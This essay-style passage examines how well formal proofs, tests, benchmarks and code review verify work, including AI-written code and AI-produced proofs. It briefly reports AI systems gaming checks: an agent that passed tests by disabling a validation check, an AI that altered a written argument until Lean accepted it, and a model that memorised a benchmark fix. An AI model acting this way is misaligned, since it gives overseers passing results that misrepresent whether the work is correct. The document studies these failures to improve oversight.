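People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone excluded zero correctly but wrote "n is a multiple of 3" instead of "n ≥ 3". Every such case reduces to n = 3, which mathematicians settled long before Wiles. Lean would accept a fairly short proof of this weaker statement, and the file could still label it "Fermat's Last Theorem".

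Checking the statement is easy when Mathlib already has all the definitions, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. It lacked some of the definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification in 2026. According to Xena, the definitions behind the statement take up around 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false, but a definition could still make the theorem too easy to prove.

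A file can also prove something true but less important than the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything, so these aren't errors in the formal proofs. But a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a paper came with Lean code would have been wrong about one time in eight.

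The written proof needs a separate check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system asked to translate an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. The theorem still holds, because Lean checked a proof of it. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't rely on the Lean check, because it covered a different argument.

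For these reasons, the quality of the shared definitions matters a lot. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. Specialists had to spend time on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function only once, and anyone can now use it to check any number of proofs. Building a library without vetting its definitions saves that time at first, but every later user then has to vet them or risk relying on wrong ones.

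### A checked proof may not bring understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared on 11 September 2026 that AI companies were harming the subject by treating its famous problems as benchmarks. In the declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major open problems. It came two months before the Riemann proof and had over 7,000 signatures by 18 September.

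According to the Chinese summary in 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the declaration mainly argues that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for understanding. A famous problem is valuable partly because people usually have to find new ideas to solve it. They then explain those ideas in talks and simplify them until students can learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that if companies produce true-or-false answers faster than people can do this, mathematics could lose the conditions in which new ideas develop. Students also become researchers by working on problems themselves.

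The declaration in effect sets a different specification. If a proof only has to establish that a theorem is true, Alpöge's files met the requirement within a day. That is enough for the many mathematicians whose published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, since those results now hold without the assumption. If a proof also has to explain why the theorem is true, no kernel can check that, so people have to study the argument for as long as it takes. De Toffoli and Duede go further and make insight part of the definition of a proof. That seems too strict, because it would leave no word for what Lean verified.

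In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians have long accepted arguments too large for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. By October, human experts had already interpreted at least one AI proof, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

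The full hypothesis will probably take much longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The 76,000-line version is more manageable, but a full-time reader would still need about eight months at a line a minute. Rubinstein has started on an explanation in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves in full.

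## Software: what passing tests and program proofs show

Very little software comes with a proof. Programmers mostly rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. People have to write the tests, but a computer can then run them on every later version with almost no further human effort. Suppose a function takes two hours to write and its tests take one. The verification ratio is 0.5 at first, but if programmers later make 50 changes of an hour each and reuse the same tests, the ratio falls to about 0.02.

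Passing tests shows only that the program gave the expected answers on the inputs tested. Even for a very short program, that can leave many other inputs unchecked.

### A wrong program that passes its tests

A shop charges $5 for shipping, or nothing on orders of $50 or more. A programmer writes this function:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The programmer then writes two tests, which check that a customer who spends $20 pays $5 and that one who spends $80 pays nothing. Both tests pass. But a customer who spends exactly $50 is wrongly charged $5, because the condition uses > instead of >=.

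If orders can be any number of cents up to $1,000, the function is wrong for one total in 100,000. By the clean-sample bound, a tester would need about 300,000 random orders for a 95% chance of hitting that total, so it would be quicker to try all 100,000. Most programs have far too many possible inputs to try them all. A function of two 64-bit numbers, for example, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The bug could also affect many more than one order in 100,000, because customers don't choose totals at random and some will add an item to reach exactly $50.

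Even a tester who could run every input would need to know the right output for each. The source of that knowledge is called an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the possibilities. An oracle can be a written specification, an older version of the program, another program that does the same job, or a person. Sometimes it is enough to know how outputs should relate to each other. For example, a sine program should give the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3, and a tester can check this without knowing the sine of 1.3.

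Using a program's own output as a test's expected answer saves work, but it can build a bug into the test. For the $50 order, the expected answer would be $5, and the test would fail as soon as someone fixed the bug. AI-written tests carry a similar risk. Wu, Feng and colleagues point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) that a generated test can be based on the same misreading of the task as the faulty code.

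### Coverage and mutation testing

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The two shipping tests have 100% coverage and still miss the bug. Coverage would also be 100% if the tests ran the function without checking its result.

Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with a small change such as > to >=, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests still pass on a changed copy, or mutant, they can't distinguish it from the original. Here they pass on the copy with >=, which alerts the programmer that no test covers an order of exactly $50. (In this case the mutant happens to be the correct program.)

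Mutation testing takes a lot of computing. A test suite that runs for 10 minutes would take about a week to run on 1,000 mutants on one machine. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. If all totals were whole dollars, "more than 50" and "at least 51" would mean the same thing, and a programmer could waste time looking for a test that distinguishes them.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. Suites with higher coverage caught more mutants (copies of a program with small, deliberate faults), but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was low to moderate.

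Mutants are artificial, so *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults. For 73% of them, tests that exposed the fault also caught additional mutants, and the share of mutants caught (the mutation score) predicted whether tests would detect real faults better than coverage did. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found that this correlation also becomes weak among suites of the same size, although suites with very high mutation scores did catch more faults. Neither coverage nor the mutation score can substitute for a miss rate. Both are more useful for finding missing tests, since a line that no test executes has certainly not been checked.

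### How much testing a reliability claim needs

The clean-sample bound applies to hours of operation as well as to items. If a program runs for T hours without failing, on inputs like those in real use, its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. The table uses the same formula to give the failure-free testing time needed to establish a given bound on the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free testing with one copy | With 1,000 copies at once |
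|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 3.4 million years | 3,400 years |

The last row is roughly what regulators and engineers have wanted from software whose failure can kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli use the example of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculate that a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and that even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

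Fixing bugs and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate doesn't make the test programme practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli re-analysed, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

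Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and decide each output by majority vote. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, presumably because programmers find the same cases difficult. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that a single program fails rarely enough.

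Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in all such cases.

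Most software can tolerate a much higher failure rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, or 50 minutes at ten tests a second. The oracle then becomes the slow part. If a person needs a minute to work out each right answer, the same tests take 500 hours.

### Tests that reject correct code

Developers usually write tests to check one particular change. Benchmarks for AI coding agents reuse those tests to evaluate thousands of changes by other authors. Audits of these benchmarks provide unusually good evidence on how often tests are wrong.

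SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the code as it was before a person fixed it. The model's change passes if it satisfies hidden tests for the fix and doesn't break the tests for existing behaviour. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers had reviewed each one to remove unfair tests.

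Many unfair tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests depended on details of the human solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out.

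The 59.4% rate applies only to these hard tasks. But it amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 even if all the others were sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, which now looks too low.

Tests for a flawed task may still be right to reject a change, because the change can have real faults too. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) includes a small check of 31 changes that had failed the tests. Project maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the code, judged that the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of the 27 tasks. That sample wasn't random either, so how often the tests reject valid changes across the whole benchmark remains quite uncertain.

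OpenAI also found that models' training data had included some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. A memorized fix still works, so the tests correctly passed it, but the score then overstates how often the model would succeed on new work, which is the acceptance rate someone needs to decide whether to delegate.

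OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks reject correct fixes, and others accept incomplete ones. The problem the engineers chose most often, for 9.4% of the tasks, was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

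### Tests that pass wrong code

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined code changes from three AI agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developer edited as part of the fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the tests in each project, 7.8% of the passing changes failed.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests on which the agent's change and the human's would give different results. It found a difference for 29.6% of the passing changes. Many of these differences were harmless, but of the 77 changes the researchers inspected by hand, 28.6% were certainly wrong. In one case, a geometry library wrongly rejected a point for having imaginary coordinates. The agent turned off the check in the mode where this happened, so the library then accepted points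 that did have imaginary coordinates. The researchers estimate that about 11% of passing changes were wrong.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure in *SWE-ABS* by combining coverage and mutation testing. Language models first wrote tests for unexecuted lines near each change. They then wrote plausible but wrong solutions that passed, and more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the changes from 30 agents that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

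One of the new tests uses a number as a database password, and 25 changes failed it because they assumed the password would be text. The human developer's version converts the password to text first, but a maintainer might not care about that difference. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that depended too closely on the human solution, though some of the rejected changes may still have been acceptable.

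Both percentages are shares of the changes that passed. The miss rate, which is the share of wrong changes that the tests passed, is higher. If the stronger tests are right, 6,143 of the 30 agents' 15,000 attempts were wrong, and the original tests passed 2,184 of those, a miss rate of 36%. The figures from Wang and colleagues imply a miss rate of about 13%. Both calculations count every change that failed the original tests as wrong, which OpenAI's audit shows isn't quite true.

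Tests that miss 36% of wrong changes can still make delegation worthwhile because they cost so little to run. If the tests already exist, the agent's own cost is negligible, and a person rewrites the 26% of changes that fail, the figures from Yu and colleagues imply that delegation costs less than manual work unless a wrong change that passes costs more than about five times as much as writing the change by hand. Many bugs in an internal tool cost less than that, but a security hole usually costs more.

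### Passing the tests and being good enough to merge

Maintainers may also reject a change that works. In METR's main experiment, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

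The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code ranged from poor style to failing to fix the problem. When tests determined success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. That fell to about 8 minutes when the maintainers decided. METR notes that the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. A single round of comments might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the experiment dates from 2025.

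The coding company Cognition has tried to build the maintainers' standards into automatic grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Besides running ordinary tests, the grader limits which files a change may touch and uses a language model to judge readability. It also checks that the agent's own tests fail on the original faulty code, which is mutation testing with the real bug as the only mutant. Each task's author also tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the grader, and to write a valid alternative that it rejects.

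One task was to write a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same as if the function had printed every line, so a test of the output can't detect the difference. But if someone later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer counted this as a reason to refuse the change.

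In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added 43% more requirements that a change must meet to score anything. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Marks are also deducted for lesser faults, so the share of changes that met every essential requirement is at least as high as the score.

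The reference solutions needed checking too. In 80% of the tasks, they differ from the code the project originally merged, and Cognition's audits often found overlooked edge cases in that merged code. In one audit, the company found a security hole and reported it to the maintainers.

Forty hours of a maintainer's time is a lot for one task, but the grader can be reused. If eight models each make five attempts at each of four settings, the work averages 15 minutes per attempt, and that average keeps falling as new models are tested.

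### Proving that a program is correct

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what a separate specification requires.

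Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, roughly nine times as much effort. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take 6 person-years, still nearly three times the effort of writing the code.

The proof exposed 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing, early use and automatic analysis had found only 16. It assumed, among other things, that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Under those assumptions, it ruled out whole classes of failure, such as crashes from invalid memory access, which no number of passed tests could have done.

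AI has made proofs of this kind much less laborious. Con-leche, the verified proof checker that Claude wrote, took Joachim Breitner only part of a summer. An operating-system kernel is a very different program, so this doesn't show how much work another seL4 would take. The seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines. At the 5,000 or so useful lines a day estimated earlier for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a proof of that length would take very roughly six weeks. Program proofs could easily be slower, and this estimate leaves out the cost of computing.

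People still have to get the specification right. seL4's specification has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as its C code, and anyone who wants to know what the proof guarantees has to understand it. The shipping function would pass a formal proof if its specification also said "more than $50" instead of "$50 or more".

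## Code review: how many defects reviewers miss

Because tests miss many defects, most software teams also have another programmer read each change. The author submits the change as a pull request, which a reviewer approves, rejects, or sends back for corrections. Reviewers can notice problems that no test checks for, such as a program that writes passwords to a log file, but experiments suggest that they often miss such problems.

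To measure a miss rate, researchers need to know which defects the code contains. They usually plant some, called seeded errors, and count how many of these the reviewers report.

### Experiments with seeded errors

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered new users for a website. About 71% of the reviewers had at least three years' professional experience. The code had two security holes. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

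All the reviewers saw the same code, but their instructions differed.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Missed the logged password | Missed MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 97% | 79% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 54% | 39% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 54% | 43% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 54% | 32% |

Only one of the 33 reviewers in the first group noticed the logged password, and that reviewer worked at a bank that warns its staff about this kind of mistake. Even allowing for the small sample, more than 80% of reviewers like these would probably miss it.

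In a study by Braz and colleagues, one sentence about security raised the share of security holes that reviewers found from 12% to 54%, about 4.5 times as many. They report that it made reviewers eight times as likely to find a hole, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The checklists helped little. The shorter one contained only questions relevant to this code, including questions about the two security holes, but more than half of the reviewers who used it still missed the logged password. Its slightly better result for MD5 could easily be due to chance.

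The researchers had removed every other defect they knew of from the code, so the experiment can't show whether people looking for security holes miss more ordinary bugs. If they do, a team that adds the sentence to its instructions will miss more ordinary bugs, which partly offsets the benefit of catching more security holes.

An earlier experiment tested whether reviewers find a security hole more easily when the attack is well known. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code came in two versions, neither of which checked what the user typed.

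In one version, an attacker could type part of a database command into the field for an employee number, and the database would run it. Textbooks describe this attack, which is called SQL injection. Even so, 28 of 80 reviewers (35%) missed the vulnerability. In the other version, an employee could buy −5 days of extra holiday and receive money instead of paying. Most reviewers (52 of 66, or 79%) missed this flaw, although anyone who thought of trying a negative number could have understood it.

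The researchers then told the reviewers that the code contained a security hole, without saying what it was, and let them look again. Of the 80 people who had missed it the first time, 60 still couldn't find it, or 41% of all participants.

The code also contained an ordinary bug in how it handled an extreme case, and 70 of the 146 reviewers (48%) missed it, so high miss rates are not limited to security defects.

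In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a web application for security holes. The developers could not find every hole, and the more experienced ones did no better than the rest, according to *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016).

Reviewers at work might do better than these participants, because they usually know the code. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the software blog Entropic Thoughts, quotes figures from Microsoft, where developers considered only 33% of comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third time.

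Other differences may instead have lowered the miss rate. The participants in both experiments by Braz's team were volunteers who knew that researchers would look at their reviews, and most people who opened the study pages never finished. Those who did were probably more motivated than a developer with other pull requests waiting. The experiments show that more than half of reviewers can miss a serious defect in a short piece of code. They don't establish a miss rate for code review in general, since the rate depends heavily on the kind of defect.

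### Reading speed

Code review grew out of code inspections, which Michael Fagan described in 1976. In an inspection, a group with fixed roles, such as a moderator, met to go through a program. Most companies now use a much less formal process in which one or two people read a change when they have time. Results from inspections may not apply to this process, but most advice about how fast to read code comes from them.

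Entropic Thoughts cites a 2003 book, which reports that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more development time. If that means 60% of the defects that would otherwise remain, the miss rate is 40% and the verification ratio is about 0.15. Entropic Thoughts also cites a 2010 book, which reports that reviewers find roughly one defect every ten minutes if they read no more than about 50 lines in that time. This rate holds only for the first hour of reviewing in a day.

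Finding one defect every ten minutes is a very good rate, but it depends on the code having plenty of defects. A reviewer who reads 300 lines in an hour and finds six has found 20 per 1,000 lines. In code with a quarter as many defects, the same reading would find one or two an hour.

The reading speed also gives a rough estimate of how long a separate security review takes to find one extra security hole. At 300 lines an hour, the 160 lines of registration code take 32 minutes. Suppose one change in 50 has a hole like the logged password, every change is about this long, and a second reviewer looks only for security problems. That reviewer would catch 46% of the holes, and the first reviewer would catch almost none. The team would find one extra hole for every 109 changes, which take about 58 hours to read. For a website that stores customers' passwords, a leak could easily cost more than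 paying a reviewer for those hours. For an internal tool with no sensitive data, the time is probably better spent elsewhere.

Several reviewers could lower the miss rate further. If each missed the logged password 54% of the time, and their misses were independent, five reviewers would all miss it less than 5% of the time. But reviewers probably tend to overlook the same attacks, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

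### What reviewers catch in real projects

Large open-source projects keep records of their reviews, so researchers can look up what reviewers wrote about a change that later turned out to be defective. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) did this for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* They collected 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect and 374 in which they missed one.

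These numbers don't give a miss rate of 42%, because the researchers counted catches and misses in different ways. They found the catches by searching review comments for words such as "overflow", and the misses by tracing later security bugs back to the changes that introduced them. The two searches could have found very different shares of the defects, and neither could include a defect that nobody has found yet. The data can still show which kinds of defect reviewers catch more often than others.

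| Type of defect | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 |
| Failure to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers mostly caught defects that they could recognise from a few lines. An experienced programmer will notice the name of a dangerous function at once. But a reviewer may have to follow the code through several files, most of which the pull request doesn't change, to see that a program uses memory after releasing it. The poor result for input checks also fits the experiment with the negative number of holidays.

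Paul and colleagues estimate that reviewers' odds of catching a defect fell by about a quarter for each extra directory the change touched. Changes that touch more directories also tend to touch more files and lines, so the study can't separate these effects. The result still supports the common advice to keep pull requests small.

More surprisingly, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a defect. Experience may make people careless, but projects may also give their hardest changes to the most experienced reviewers, and it is hard to separate these explanations using the records.

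Evidence on whether having more reviewers helps is also mixed. In the Chromium browser project, di Biase and colleagues found early signs that reviews by more than two people caught more security problems. In the Chromium OS study, the number of reviewers made no significant difference.

### The dispute over Microsoft's 15%

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper by three Microsoft researchers, is best known for reporting that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. The blog Entropic Thoughts objects that this share of comments doesn't show how many defects reviewers found.

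The share of review comments that concern defects does not show what share of defects reviewers miss. Suppose two teams each receive 400 review comments, of which 60 identify different defects and 340 are about names, layout and design. The share of comments that concern defects is 15% for both teams, but if the first team's code has 60 defects and the second's has 600, the first team's reviewers miss none while the second's miss 90%.

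The post errs slightly in the other direction by arguing that if reviews had four comments on average, more than half of them would have flagged a defect. The figure would be 60% if the comments about defects were spread evenly, with at most one per review. If each comment independently had a 15% chance of being about a defect, 48% of reviews with four comments would include one. If defects cluster in a few bad changes, the figure could be much lower.

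Di Biase and colleagues read 1,155 randomly chosen review comments from the Chromium browser project and found that about 1% raised a security problem. This could be because reviewers missed many security problems or because the code had few. We could only tell by planting known errors in the code or by checking it again much more thoroughly.

A team that judged code review only by the defects it catches would undervalue it. Reviewers also ask for clearer code, which makes later changes easier, and they learn how the program works.

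### When AI writes most of the code

The figures so far come from teams in which people wrote code about as fast as others could read it. That has changed quickly, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

The most detailed evidence on how AI coding affects review comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and the average active developer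 submitted 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, partly because the company had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The next table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
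| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they silently approved roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a silent approval stayed the same only because the total number of pull requests grew so much.

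Pull requests that no person reviewed increased much more, about ninefold, because the total tripled and their share of it rose from 11% to 32%.

A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found no problems, but careful reading would have taken much more time than before, because the median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If every pull request had been the median size, reading one developer's monthly output at 300 lines an hour would have taken about two and a half hours in early 2025 and nine hours in April 2026. The real totals must be higher, since a few pull requests are far longer than the median.

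Thorough human review also became slower. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others of similar size to go from first human review to merging. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, since those reviewers didn't get faster.

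### What a flat revert rate shows

One measure suggests that the code stayed just as good, which would make all this matter less. When a change causes trouble, developers can revert it by submitting another change that undoes it. At this company, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start.

The stable share of reverted pull requests is evidence that few of the new ones were badly broken. If many had crashed the product, someone would have had to revert them, and the share would have risen. But with three times as many pull requests, a stable share still means nearly three times as many reverts, and customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the percentage.

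Counting reverts also misses many defects. Neither hole in the registration code would lead to a revert until someone found it, perhaps years later, because the website still works while it writes passwords to a log. The study had only ten months of data from after the company set its goal, so defects that take a long time to surface had little chance to appear.

Developers often repair a defect with a further change instead of undoing the original, and those repairs did increase. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They can't tell whether the fixes were for new defects or old ones. AI makes it easier to work through a backlog of known bugs, so the rise could be good news. They also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers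 were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, although they didn't establish whether the fixes concerned the same code.

Even a perfect count of escaped defects wouldn't measure how well people were reviewing. Defects get through in 4% of all changes if 10% of changes are defective and review misses 40% of those, or if 5% are defective and review misses 80%. A company could move from the first case to the second without noticing, and it would then depend much more on the AI continuing to write good code. Automated reviewers might also be catching what people used to catch. To find out, the company could plant a few defects and see which reviewers catch them, as long as someone removes the defects before release.

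The results come from one company with generous AI budgets and many new code bases. Its reviewers may have been under more pressure than most.

### Reviews in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in public code, using merged pull requests from 224 organisations on GitHub. They compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. All the organisations develop AI or have notable AI projects, so the results may not apply to other software.

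A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with visible AI use. This gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it probably comes from a small number of people who submit a lot of AI-written code.

People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from 42 accounts that each had at least 300 merged in a single quarter, presumably by automating the work. This was the lowest rate, down from about half in 2024. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to about 40%.

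Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per 1,000 lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with visible AI use and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread over far more code. The median reviewer at the software company did much the same.

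Reviewers can leave fewer comments per line without missing more defects. AI-written code is often longer than necessary and may contain fewer of the small style problems that people used to comment on. Some authors also use AI without leaving any trace, which would explain why the two groups of pull requests have become more alike.

### What reviewers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and received 2,590 survey responses from others there (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week, which is somewhat more than the old estimate of 15%.

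About 56% of respondents said it had become harder to keep up with reviews since their colleagues started using AI to write code, and 22% said it had become easier. Around 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said that authors in a hurry want an approval rather than a review.

Reviewers also described changes in the code itself. About 60% said they received overly large pull requests more often, which is worrying given the results from Chromium OS. About 40% said they saw subtly wrong code more often, while 26% said they saw it less often. In one case, an AI system fixed a bug in an email program but broke the way almost everyone reads their mail, and the team noticed only after merging the change.

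Reviewers often get less help from authors than they used to. Of the respondents, 49% said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain a change. Reviewers could once skim a small change from a colleague with a good record, but one interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get, because nobody can tell how much of it the author has read.

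These are opinions, and only about 9% of the developers who received the survey responded. Developers unhappy with code review may have been more likely to respond. Of the other respondents, who answered a separate set of questions about using AI as a reviewer, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. But among the respondents who answered the workload questions, those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to ask AI for help.

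### Moving the work back to the author

Using AI to write code can save the author an hour but add two hours to the reviewer's work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about this problem in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Most were willing to review an AI-written pull request if it was limited in scope, the author explained the reasons for it and had tested it beyond the automatic checks, and someone would take responsibility for it afterwards.

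When respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues named the two most helpful remedies, they most often included a similar one, expecting authors to review their own code before asking anyone else to. This seems sensible because an author knows what the change is for and should find an obvious mistake faster than a stranger would. It could also reduce the number of pull requests, since each one would take its author more work. Neither survey measured whether self-review reduces the number of defects missed in review.

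A good explanation from the author takes extra effort to write but makes a code change quicker to check, a little like a certificate. Unlike a certificate, it is useful only if the reviewer trusts the person who supplied it. AI can write a polished description and a set of tests for a change that nobody has understood.

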